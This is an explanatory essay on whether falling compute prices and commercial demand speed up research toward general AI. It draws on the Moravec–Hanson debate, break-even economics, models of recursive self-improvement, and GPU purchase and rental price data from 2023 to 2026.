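# Will cheap hardware and commercial demand speed up research on general AI?

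## What exactly is claimed, and what does a reader need to know first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at about human level or better. Some researchers have long argued that cheaper computing will speed up research on AGI, because more people could afford to experiment with such systems and customers would become willing to pay to run them. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. The main objection is that AGI may have no productive use even at a low price.

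### The chain of five links

Written out in full, the argument has five links:

1. Compute, the quantity of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, gets cheaper.
2. General AI becomes affordable, both to build and to run.
3. Buyers want it, because it earns or saves them more than it costs.
4. Money and people move into research on it.
5. That research goes faster.

These claims are separate, and any of them can be false while the others are true. A single calculation can get cheaper while the number of calculations a general system needs grows even faster, so the total cost rises. Companies can raise money and spend most of it on things other than research. Twice as many researchers can find no more than before if something other than computing holds them back. The economist Hanson (1998) raised that last doubt with Moravec in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, arguing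 that many AI researchers believed their programs lacked knowledge rather than speed, and that in such fields there is no particular reason for progress to track hardware. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but thought that computer power set the pace under the conditions of the time.

The links also need not occur in the order listed. Investors act on expected sales, so they can fund research for years before anyone knows whether buyers want the product. They can also withdraw quickly if the sales never come.

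### Cheap to build and cheap to run

Price-performance is the amount of computing power a dollar buys. If $1,000 bought a machine that did one billion operations a second last year and buys one that does two billion today, price-performance has doubled. Moravec tracked it by plotting the computing power that $1,000 would buy in each year since 1900.

Whether general AI is affordable is a further question, because an AI system costs money both to train and to run. Training produces the model, and inference runs it for users. A company may spend months training a speech recogniser on recorded voices, and a customer's phone then runs inference briefly each time the customer dictates a message. Moravec wrote of "decoupling training from use". He pictured factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, doing the learning once for many copies.

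Training is therefore a cost the developer pays up front, while the cost of inference recurs with every use. If training costs $100 million, for example, that is $100,000 each for a thousand customers but $10 each for ten million, at which point most of the cost per customer is inference. So whether the system is affordable at all depends partly on the number of buyers, which makes the second and third links more closely connected than the list suggests.

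The break-even price is the price of compute at which a machine does a job as cheaply as a person does. Moravec suggested that human-like machines would become economical when their "brains" cost about $1,000. That threshold looks far too low. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the timing of advanced AI, estimates that a $1,000 brain lasting a few years and working 40 hours a week would cost about $0.16 an hour and could earn at least several hundred times as much. If the machine could do the job and its other costs stayed small, a buyer would profit even at a price hundreds of times higher than Moravec's. If computer performance doubled every year, as Moravec believed it was doing in the late 1990s, a threshold 300 times higher would be reached about eight years sooner.

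There may be no single price at which machines break even with human workers. *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (AI Impacts, 2017) considers what happens if doubling the hardware more than doubles the useful work. A cluster that costs as much as a thousand people might then do the work of a thousand people before any machine could replace one person for one person's pay. If extra hardware brings less than proportional gains, the small machine breaks even first. AI Impacts left open which case would hold for AGI.

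### Push and pull

Economists have two explanations of why research happens. In demand pull, the prospect of sales motivates research, as when a firm hires speech researchers because call centres would pay for automatic transcription. In technology push, a new technical possibility prompts research, as when a laboratory with no customer in mind tries a bigger program on a new, faster computer and finds that the program can read handwriting.

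In the five-link chain, cheap compute pushes research forward by letting researchers try things they could not try before, and demand from paying customers pulls it forward. Moravec relied on both. He held that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get better hardware, and in the exchange with his commentators he hoped that a mass market for utility robots would bring "investment dwarfing any government program".

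This affects how strong the main objection is. If customers never want general AI, the pull disappears but the push remains, since universities, governments and hobbyists can still experiment with cheap machines. That may be enough if a university can pay for a serious attempt. But research without customers will probably be slow if only a very large company can raise the money, however good the price-performance of the hardware.

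### Where the objection strikes

Critics who doubt that AGI has a productive use are denying that buyers want it. They can still accept that compute gets cheaper and that somebody could build AGI. Their denial takes two forms, which are easy to confuse.

One form of the objection is that specialised systems, meaning programs built or trained for one task or a narrow group of tasks, will win the market. A hospital that wants its X-rays read will buy whatever reads X-rays best for the money. A critic could also cite Moravec, who wrote that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of one specialised for a task, though he meant computers in general rather than AI models. He added that a universal machine can be reprogrammed for a new task, whereas the owner of a specialised one has to replace it.

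Cheaper compute changes this trade-off. Suppose a general system costs $10 to do some job and a specialised one costs $1. If compute becomes a hundred times cheaper, they cost 10 cents and 1 cent. The general system still costs ten times as much, but saving 9 cents may no longer justify the trouble of commissioning a separate program for every job. Falling prices therefore weaken the objection when it is based on running costs, but not when it is based on the specialised program giving better answers.

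*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and disputes that generality is a sensible target. It argues that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, and that no one with finite resources could build a system that performs at or above human level at everything.

The other form of the objection is that general AI works and people use it, but it adds little value. An AI assistant might draft a contract in one minute instead of two hours, but if the client then waits three weeks for the other side's lawyers, the deal closes on nearly the same date as before.

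The two forms lead to different predictions. If specialised systems win, firms will spend freely on AI, but the money will go to narrow products, so AI research as a whole may boom while general AI gets little of the funding. If general AI adds little, firms will try it, see no gain and eventually stop paying. Heavy spending on "AI" therefore doesn't refute the view that specialised systems will win, and heavy use doesn't show that the output is valuable.

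### AGI and the models on sale

A general-purpose model is a single trained model sold for many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It need not be an AGI, which would have to manage nearly any desk job. A model that writes code, translates and drafts letters is general-purpose even if it cannot learn a new job over several months as an ordinary employee does.

Two scales help to distinguish these. The "Levels of AGI" framework by Morris and colleagues, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises, separates depth (how well a system performs a given task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it covers). A chess program has great depth and almost no breadth. General-purpose models have breadth but very uneven depth, and AGI requires both breadth and depth.

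How uneven AI abilities appear depends on the test. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires AGI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and applies to AI systems the kinds of test that psychologists use on people. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, and concluded that current AIs were narrower than educated humans overall but far better at some specific tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, also concludes that these systems do not pass, because the 2025 definition demands parity across the whole range of abilities and the systems had critical gaps, notably in storing long-term memories. Those results only cover models up to 2025, and a different definition could lead to a different conclusion about the same model.

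For this reason, sales of today's models are only partial evidence of demand for AGI. They may overstate the demand for generality. If most customers use a general-purpose model for one thing, such as programming, they could one day switch to a specialised product. But sales may also understate the demand for AGI. If a model does four-fifths of a job, a person still has to do the rest, so the employer saves part of a salary at best. A system that did the whole job could be worth much more than a quarter extra, because the employer would no longer need to supervise it or wait for it.

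Sales are much better evidence about whether money goes into research. A company can spend its revenue on researchers and chips whether or not its product meets anyone's definition of AGI.

### Three meanings of "faster"

Research could speed up in three ways. Suppose AI researchers produce 100 useful results a year. New money might raise output to 200 a year permanently, so research is faster, but output doesn't grow after that. Output might instead double every year, which is a higher but constant growth rate. Or the growth rate itself might keep rising, so that output doubles in the first year, triples in the next, then quadruples.

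| Results in each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting step up | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Yearly doubling | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Growth rate that keeps rising | 100 | 200 | 600 | 2,400 | 12,000 |

The second-year figure is 200 in all three rows. Someone with data from only the first two years could truthfully report that research had accelerated, but could not tell which row matched their situation.

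The old argument requires only the lasting step up. Moravec expected AI to keep pace with hardware that doubled in performance every year, which is closer to the yearly doubling. Neither amounts to an "intelligence explosion". People often quote evidence for one row as if it supported the row below it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define the bottom row precisely. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the growth rate of AI technology rises as the technology improves, with outside inputs such as human researchers held fixed. Whether this happens depends on how strongly past progress contributes to new progress. If a 1% improvement in existing algorithms raises the yearly flow of new improvements by less than 1%, percentage growth falls over time. At exactly 1% it stays constant, and above 1% it rises. By this measure, even the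 lasting step up counts as a gradual slowdown. A field with 1,000 results that adds 200 a year grows by 20% at first, but by only 10% once it has 2,000.

More money alone does not push a field over that threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the boost that better AI gives to later AI research with the rate at which the remaining problems get harder. When the boost is larger, each gain leads to bigger gains in the next round of development. In his basic model, extra compute, spending or researchers speed up progress but do not change this comparison. He also warns that a process that has just begun to amplify itself can be hard to tell from ordinary acceleration, which makes the second year in the table hard to interpret.

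Burtsev treats spending as an outside input. Cunningham and colleagues also build a version of their model in which AI progress funds the spending, because better AI brings in revenue that buys the compute to improve AI further. The five links then form a loop, with faster research leading back to more sales. They think this loop is self-evidently already happening at individual companies.

In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, the strength of the commercial circle depends on how much revenue, or economic output, responds to better AI. If general AI adds nothing of value, as the main objection holds, that response is zero and every term that runs through customers vanishes, but the term for AI's help with its own research remains. They also allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets better rapidly at improving algorithms but much more slowly at the work customers pay for. Research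 on AI could then speed up with hardly any demand for the product, as long as somebody kept paying for the computers.

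## How did the argument arise, and how does it run?

The question of who would pay for the computers arose before computers were cheap. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) expected the first machine of human intelligence to cost an enormous sum. He thought it would still be "cheap at the price", so on his view nobody had to wait for cheap hardware. He reasoned that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably build one with that of a human baby, at many times the expense. For a small percentage more, they could give it the intelligence of a baby Newton. Its owners could then educate the machine and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

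Later versions of the argument start from falling prices. Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, guessed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million and that the price would halve every four years. At that rate, it would fall to about $310,000 in twenty years. He concluded that artificial intelligence would eventually cost less than human intelligence. He added that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but training the next would cost very little because the owner could copy the first machine's memory. Like everyone in this early debate, he had AGI in mind; general-purpose models did not exist yet.

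Solomonoff thought, though, that the main obstacle was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, not hardware. He thought finding one could take 1 to 50 years, and that too few people were working on it. He blamed the shortage partly on companies' new demand for expert systems, programs that apply a large store of facts about one field. The jobs this created had drawn many bright graduate students away from general theory. So by his account, demand for AI in 1985 was slowing research on general AI.

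He also worked out what spending would do once human-level machines existed and could join the computer scientists. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is yearly spending on machines, scaled so that *R* = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices. Then:

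*dc/dt* = *R* × *x*

*d*(ln *x*)/*dt* = *A* × *c*

Spending adds machines to the community, and a larger community improves price-performance faster. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, which makes price-performance double every four years as long as the community stays at its original size. Together, the two equations make the community grow to infinity in under 5 years if *R* is 1, about 11 years if *R* is 0.1, and about 21 years if *R* is 0.01. Spending a hundred times less therefore makes the time less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations break down near that point, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

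### Moravec and the thirty-year stall

Moravec's 1998 paper estimated how much computing power it would take to match the brain. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

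An estimate like this could easily be wrong by a large factor. Anders Sandberg, another commentator on the paper, made a rough count of signals in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times more. But if computers double in power every year, as Moravec believed, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years.

Moravec's more original claim was that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the computers that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Military funding had shrunk and the number of research groups had grown, so each group bought a cheaper machine and got roughly the same speed as before. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his book, put the price of a typical AI machine at $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s.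 These figures are loose, since the paper has AI groups of the 1960s using machines that cost a few million. By 1990 even a low-end personal computer ran at 1 MIPS, and researchers had no reason to buy anything slower. From then on the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998, and programs began to read text and recognise speech.

If this is right, cheaper hardware did very little for AI for thirty years. Progress depends on how much computing power each project can buy, and budgets fell about as fast as the price of computing. Falling prices let many more groups take part, but Moravec saw little progress come of that.

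There were exceptions. Computer makers lent their best machines to chess programmers because a winning program brought them millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. Moravec believed that oil exploration and intelligence gathering also had regular access to the largest computers because the return on investment was so high. So even during the stall, demand made powerful computers available where somebody profited, but only for specialised systems.

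The largest supercomputers of 1998 came within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He thought nobody would devote one to producing a single "ersatz-human" when millions of real humans were available and physicists needed the machine for simulations that no person could do. He therefore set the condition that hardware matching the brain cost only $1,000, which he expected to happen in the 2020s.

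Moravec hoped that the mass market for utility robots would form well before then. He preferred robots to computers because a robot has to see and move for itself, so each small advance in AI makes it a better product. With a desktop computer, the user can handle the hard parts of a problem by typing in the data and acting on the results. He expected robotics to grow into a much bigger industry than the information industry of the 1990s.

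### Four ways to divide a budget

Hanson noted the awkward implication that, if computing power per researcher sets the pace, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving their computers to the rest. Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would have increased their power a hundredfold, a gain of about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that this still favoured the plan, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each ten times better equipped.

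Moravec responded with a small model. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a standard workstation with full support. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, full human performance needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. A bigger budget buys proportionally more power. He then compared four ways of dividing the money. The last two columns of the table are not his. One gives the unrounded dates, and the other shows what happens if the dismissed researchers' salaries are also spent on computers.

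| Researchers | Computer budget for each | Total cost per year | Full AI, according to Moravec | Unrounded | With saved salaries spent on computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $200 million | Year 20 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| 500 | $200,000 | $150 million | Year 19 | 18.9 | 18.3 |
| 125 | $800,000 | $112.5 million | Year 17 | 16.9 | 16.0 |
| 10 | $10 million | $101 million | Year 14 | 13.3 | 12.3 |

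The standard workstation has to become a million times more powerful, which takes 19.9 doublings. Doubling each researcher's budget saves one year, and multiplying it by a hundred saves 6.6 years. Moravec's dates match these figures if he counted the years elapsed and rounded up. He kept the computer budget at $100 million in all four plans, so their total costs differ. Firing 990 people saves $99 million a year in salaries, which he left unspent. Spending it on computers would bring the last date forward by another year.

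The AI of year 14 would run on a computer that costs $10 million a year, while a researcher costs $100,000. If the computer's price halves every year, this hundredfold gap takes almost seven years to close. By then it is about year 20, when the first plan produces an AI on a $100,000 workstation anyway. In this model, concentrating the budget makes the first AI arrive about six years sooner but does not change the date at which an AI costs no more than a researcher. Moravec made a similar point when he wrote that few applications would be worth $10 million a year. The result would change if the early AI helped to make hardware cheaper, as Solomonoff had assumed.

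The bigger weakness is that the number of researchers doesn't affect the calculated date. One researcher with the whole $100 million would finish in year 10. Moravec knew this was absurd. He said that ten people could not get through enough trial and error, since many contributions depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". The arithmetic doesn't account for this, so Hanson asked for a production function, an equation for the rate of successful trials given the number of researchers and their computing power. Without one, nobody can say which of the four plans is best, or whether doubling the whole budget would save more than a year.

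Hanson added that if researchers could be hired in any number without getting less productive, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware was cheap enough. Waiting would save money because the funder could keep it invested until then. On Moravec's figures, a thousand researchers working for 20 years cost $4 billion in all, the same as 20,000 researchers working only in year 20. At the 10% return that Moravec assumed, the steady plan requires setting aside about $1.7 billion today, and the late plan about $0.6 billion.

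The late plan fails if discoveries build on one another, because twenty thousand newcomers cannot get through twenty successive steps in a year. Moravec compares AI research with evolution, which works by small steps that each depend on the last, and this suggests that discoveries do build on one another. Still, the arithmetic shows a problem with the first link of the argument. Falling prices can delay work as well as encourage it, because the prospect of cheaper hardware next year is a reason to put off research this year.

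### Was speed really the bottleneck?

Moravec's evidence that AI keeps pace with hardware came from chess, image analysis, speech recognition and handwriting recognition. Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided exactly these fields because they looked limited by processor speed, so progress there tells us little about the fields where programs seemed to lack knowledge. Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only conscious reasoning, when most human skill is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether gathering that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware, but got no direct answer.

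Moravec could have drawn a better reply from his own paper than the one he gave. It reports that at 1 MIPS the best vision programs were carefully written by hand, but at 100 MIPS programs could adjust themselves from examples better than their overworked programmers could. Similarly, text recognition programs of the late 1980s relied on hand-made descriptions of letter shapes, while the best ones ten years later learned everything from data. Carnegie Mellon's speech recogniser Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. If a program can extract knowledge from examples, a shortage of knowledge becomes partly a shortage of computing power. That works only where examples exist, and Hanson could have answered that nobody had them for common sense.

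Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, made a related complaint. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but it had achieved little. He argued that intelligence required the right structure as well as speed, and that researchers still did not know how to represent complex knowledge, or space and time. Fast search had worked for chess, but Go was much harder and everyday thinking harder still.

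Moravec replied that people underrated scale. He noted that a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, and no mouse has human intelligence, while AI programs had run on a hundred-millionth of human computing power. He also pointed to research robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but could drive across the country by the late 1990s. Those robots had better programs as well as faster processors, so we can't tell from their progress how much each contributed. The mouse comparison is a good argument that scale is necessary, but Duch had already agreed that it was.

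### Would anyone pay before it was cheap?

Villa challenged the idea that AI had to wait for affordable machines. He argued that a $20 million attempt at human-level AI would be worth making just to prove it possible, since governments had spent vastly more to decide between theories of particle physics. He added that if $20 million bought a machine close to human intelligence, $30 or $40 million might buy one that exceeded it, and the machines could then improve themselves and become very cheap. Good had made the same argument in 1962 with a higher cost.

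Moravec thought the cost would be at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed in the payoff. He compared AI with atomic physics before the Second World War, which was a small, odd field until governments saw that it could produce a bomb. He recalled that governments had believed in AI in the 1960s, when they funded projects such as automatic translation on a national scale, but the gap in computing power was too large for the money to close. Because hardware was improving exponentially, while more money bought only a proportional increase in computing power, he preferred to work patiently towards AI around 2020.

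Both men were talking about one machine, but the commercial case changes if the machine can be copied. Hanson later estimated, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, that the first human-level machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. He noted that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human labour would have an enormous market. A development cost of $10 billion would be absurd for one artificial worker, but spread over a million copies it comes to $10,000 each, which can be reasonable provided that somebody will lend the money before the first machine works.

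The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that nobody would have to take such a leap. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he argued that every step towards very intelligent machines brings "enormous economic payoffs". People want better software, better medicines and relief from dull or dangerous work, and armies want AI too. Profits from each generation would pay for the next. He also expected funding to rise steeply as AI neared human level, because each further improvement would then be worth much more. He estimated that AI laboratories would get machines with the power of a brain up to ten years after the first such supercomputer was built, or sooner if funders saw the potential in time.

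Solomonoff's graduate students are a counterexample of sorts, because expert systems were profitable and the money led people away from general AI. Profits at every step will move a field towards AGI only if the next profitable product is also a step in that direction.

Hanson raised a different problem in his essay. He compared the jobs people do to a landscape and the abilities of machines to a rising sea. If many jobs lie on one wide plateau just above the water, a small further rise floods them all. He expected this especially if the first machines able to do those jobs were computer copies of human brains. That supports Bostrom's view that funding would jump near human level. But it also means that the improvements just before the plateau might earn little, so someone would have to fund them in the hope of later returns.

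A postscript that Bostrom added in 2005 offers a partial test of the argument. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for a brain, but Bostrom knew of no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. That would not have surprised Duch, or Moravec, who had predicted that people would use such machines for other things. In 2008 Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

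### The break-even condition

How cheap must a machine be before an employer prefers it to a person? Suppose the person costs *w* dollars an hour, including everything the employer pays on top of wages. The machine produces *q* times as much in an hour as the person does. It uses compute that costs *c* dollars an hour, and it needs supervision, checking and repair that cost *s* dollars an hour. An hour's worth of human output then costs (*c* + *s*)/*q* from the machine, so the machine is cheaper when

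*c* + *s* < *q* × *w*

and the break-even price of compute is *q* × *w* − *s*.

Suppose a worker costs $50 an hour and a machine does 80% as much, so its work is worth $40 an hour. If supervision costs $10 for every hour the machine runs, the employer can pay up to $30 an hour for compute. If supervision costs $40, the employer saves nothing even if compute is free. Cheap hardware can reduce the compute cost *c* to zero, but it doesn't directly reduce the supervision cost *s*.

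For AGI, *q* is about 1 or more and *s* should be small, since a system that can do nearly all mental work can do most of its own checking. The price of compute is then the deciding factor, as Moravec assumed. But if a general-purpose model makes mistakes that a person must find, its buyers may care far more about *q* and *s* than about the price of chips.

A machine can also be worth a very high price if it is productive enough. Moravec's $10 million AI would break even against researchers paid $100,000 if it did the work of a hundred of them. Good and Villa were in effect counting on a large *q*.

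Katja Grace of AI Impacts expected somebody to build an AI by the time it cost about $1 million, rather than Moravec's $1,000. She reasoned that a computer that lasts three years and replaces a $50-an-hour worker should be worth about $1 million. The computer would have to work long hours to be worth that much. At $50 an hour, three years of 40-hour weeks are worth $312,000, while three years of running day and night are worth $1.3 million. Moravec may have been thinking of what a household would pay for a robot, which would fit his hopes for a mass market, but Grace wrote that she did not understand his position well.

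A higher threshold makes Moravec's forecast harder to defend. Grace calculated that at 2015 hardware prices, 100 million MIPS cost about $3 an hour, less than the wage of almost any worker in a rich country. She remarked that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have happened. It had not, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong. Matching the brain may take far more computing than the retina suggests, or the software may have been missing, as Duch and Hanson had suspected. Three estimates for detailed brain simulations ranged from $100,000 to $1 trillion an hour at the same prices. That range is so wide that it hardly matters whether the threshold is $1,000 or $1 million.

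### The price of compute is what else it could do

The cost *c* needs to be defined carefully. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy that already has AGI, where computers can do any kind of work given enough compute. (Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.) Each kind of work takes a certain amount of compute, α, to replace one unit of human labour. A unit of compute is worth *A*, the output it adds in its best use. A machine takes over a task once *A* × α falls to the wage.

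*A* is an opportunity cost. Suppose an hour of computing costs $3 in electricity and wear, but a drug company would pay $60 for it. If a clerk earns $40 an hour and an hour of the clerk's work takes an hour of computing, the clerk keeps the job, because the computer's owner earns more by serving the drug company. Moravec gave the same reason for leaving supercomputers to the physicists. As the economy adds compute, demand from the most valuable uses is met, *A* falls, and the clerk's job becomes worth automating.

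Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while everything else expands. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, and hospitality may be supplementary. He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, but that people may keep some of the supplementary work for good, because the compute it would take is worth more elsewhere. So there may be no demand for AGI to do a job even if it can. This only partly supports critics who say that AGI has no productive use at all, because Restrepo's model assumes that AGI can do every kind of work and that every kind adds to output.

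He also lets AGI do science. Technology then improves at a rate equal to the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 3, technology improves by 10% a year. Faster compute growth speeds up science, but the rate of improvement settles down rather than exploding.

How the economy gets to that point depends on what is scarce. If compute is scarce, firms know how to automate a task before it is worth doing, and they wait for *A* to fall. Moravec described this case, in which a steady fall in price makes one job after another affordable to automate. If the methods are scarce, compute is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as somebody works out how. This is closer to the view of Duch and of Hanson's colleagues, who expect cheaper chips not to increase sales of AGI until somebody finds the missing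 idea. Restrepo takes the dates of those ideas as given, so his model can't be used to determine whether cheap hardware would bring them sooner.

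## Has computing become cheap, and for whom?

"Cheap hardware" can refer to the price of a unit of calculation for someone who buys chips, an hour on a rented chip, a task done by an AI model, or the training of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Since 2023, calculation on purchased chips has become cheaper, while training a frontier model has become far more expensive. Rental prices fell for about two years and then rose again. The price of a task depends on how good the work has to be.

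All this evidence is about today's general-purpose models and the chips that run them. Nobody knows how much compute an AGI would need, so we can't say how close any of these prices is to the price at which an AGI would break even.

### A unit of calculation

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia receives most of the money spent on them. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated how much computing power buyers got per dollar in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025. It divided the combined peak speed of all the chips sold, across 24 kinds, by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The fitted trend rises 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, computing power per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, slower than the yearly doubling Moravec relied on.

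Chips run faster when they work with shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI therefore multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. If a chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, its score stays the same.

Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced the H100, the chip that had taken most of the spending until then. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that chips bought in early 2023 averaged 0.92 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. The average was 0.98 times in the second quarter of 2024 and 2.3 times at the end of 2025. Over the whole two and three-quarter years, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year, somewhat less than the fitted trend. Because it was nearly flat and then jumped, the estimated growth rate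 depends a good deal on how one fits the trend.

An older Epoch AI analysis found slower growth. Across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a rise of about 33% a year. The difference doesn't prove that progress has sped up. The older analysis counted each model once, regardless of sales, and measured speed on 32-bit numbers. Modern AI training typically uses shorter ones, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out. For the 26 GPUs in the older data that researchers commonly used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a 95% interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years, which includes the newer figure of 1.7 years.

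Some buyers get much more computing for their money than others. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e, designed mainly for Google's own use, gave about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, the highest-revenue chip that quarter. Part of the gap is Nvidia's profit margin, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. An outside customer would probably pay more.

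The 49% figure also rests on peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs can fall well short of those. It covers only the chip, not the server around it. The series stops just before server prices jumped in 2026, so it may be a poor guide to that year.

### An hour on a rented chip

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour. The H100's rental prices are the best documented, though no single series covers their whole history. Eugene Cheah, co-founder of a company that runs open models for customers, reports in *$2 H100s* that the chip first rented for about $4.70 an hour in 2023, then for more than $8 as start-ups rushed to train their own models. By August 2024, anyone willing to bid for a few days or weeks of use could rent one for $1 to $2 an hour.

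Customers who signed long contracts seem to have paid less at the peak. The contract prices listed with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* ran from $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023. But Cheah remembers providers asking for more than $4 that year, even on commitments of three to five years.

The price of a one-year contract fell to $1.70 in October 2025 and then rose 38% to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent. Each month it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and checks their answers against actual deals.

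Figures for late 2026 come from other indexes. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 on 28 November but did not name the index. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that, in the same week in mid-October, an index of transactions with neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

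| Date | H100, dollars per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.70, later over 8 | Market rates, according to Cheah |
| First half of 2023 | 2.70 to 3.40 | Contracts, SemiAnalysis |
| Early 2024 | About 2.85 | Several providers, according to Cheah |
| August 2024 | 1 to 2 | Auctions of short slots, according to Cheah |
| October 2025 | 1.70 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis |
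| March 2026 | 2.35 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis |
| Mid-October 2026 | 2.74 | Neocloud transactions, EconoTimes |
| 28 November 2026 | 2.95 | Unnamed index, EconoTimes |

The measure changes partway through the last four rows, so they can't be read as one continuous rise of 74%. But list prices have also risen. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, a neocloud, raised its on-demand H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

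People in the market had instead expected H100 rents to fall sharply. In 2024 Cheah forecast that rents would fall by at least 40% a year and advised against buying H100s. At that pace, a rent of $2.85 in early 2024 would have fallen to about $1 by early 2026. SemiAnalysis recalls a general belief that H100 rents would drop considerably once Blackwell chips arrived, because the new chips compute at lower cost.

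### Why old chips became dearer

The first cause was demand, which SemiAnalysis attributes to image and video generation and above all to AI agents, programs that work through many steps of a job on their own and use a lot of compute. By March 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Those who couldn't get new chips took old ones, and for some training work the H100 was still the best value. AI companies also renewed their H100 contracts, some until 2028, so few of the chips came back onto the market.

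A shortage of memory chips also made AI servers more expensive. These servers need a lot of memory to hold the model and the data it is working on. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on track to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of the parts. As a result, some operators delayed or abandoned new installations, which kept new chips off the rental market.

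Owners of H100s already in data centres had bought the chips' memory at the old price, so their costs had barely changed. They could still charge more, because anyone who wanted to add capacity now had to pay the new prices. Cheah put the cost of installing one H100 at $50,000 or more, excluding electricity and cooling. To bring in $50,000, the chip would have to run non-stop for 3.4 years at $1.70 an hour, or 1.9 years at $2.95. This fits Restrepo's point that the price of compute depends on what else people could do with it, not on what it cost to make.

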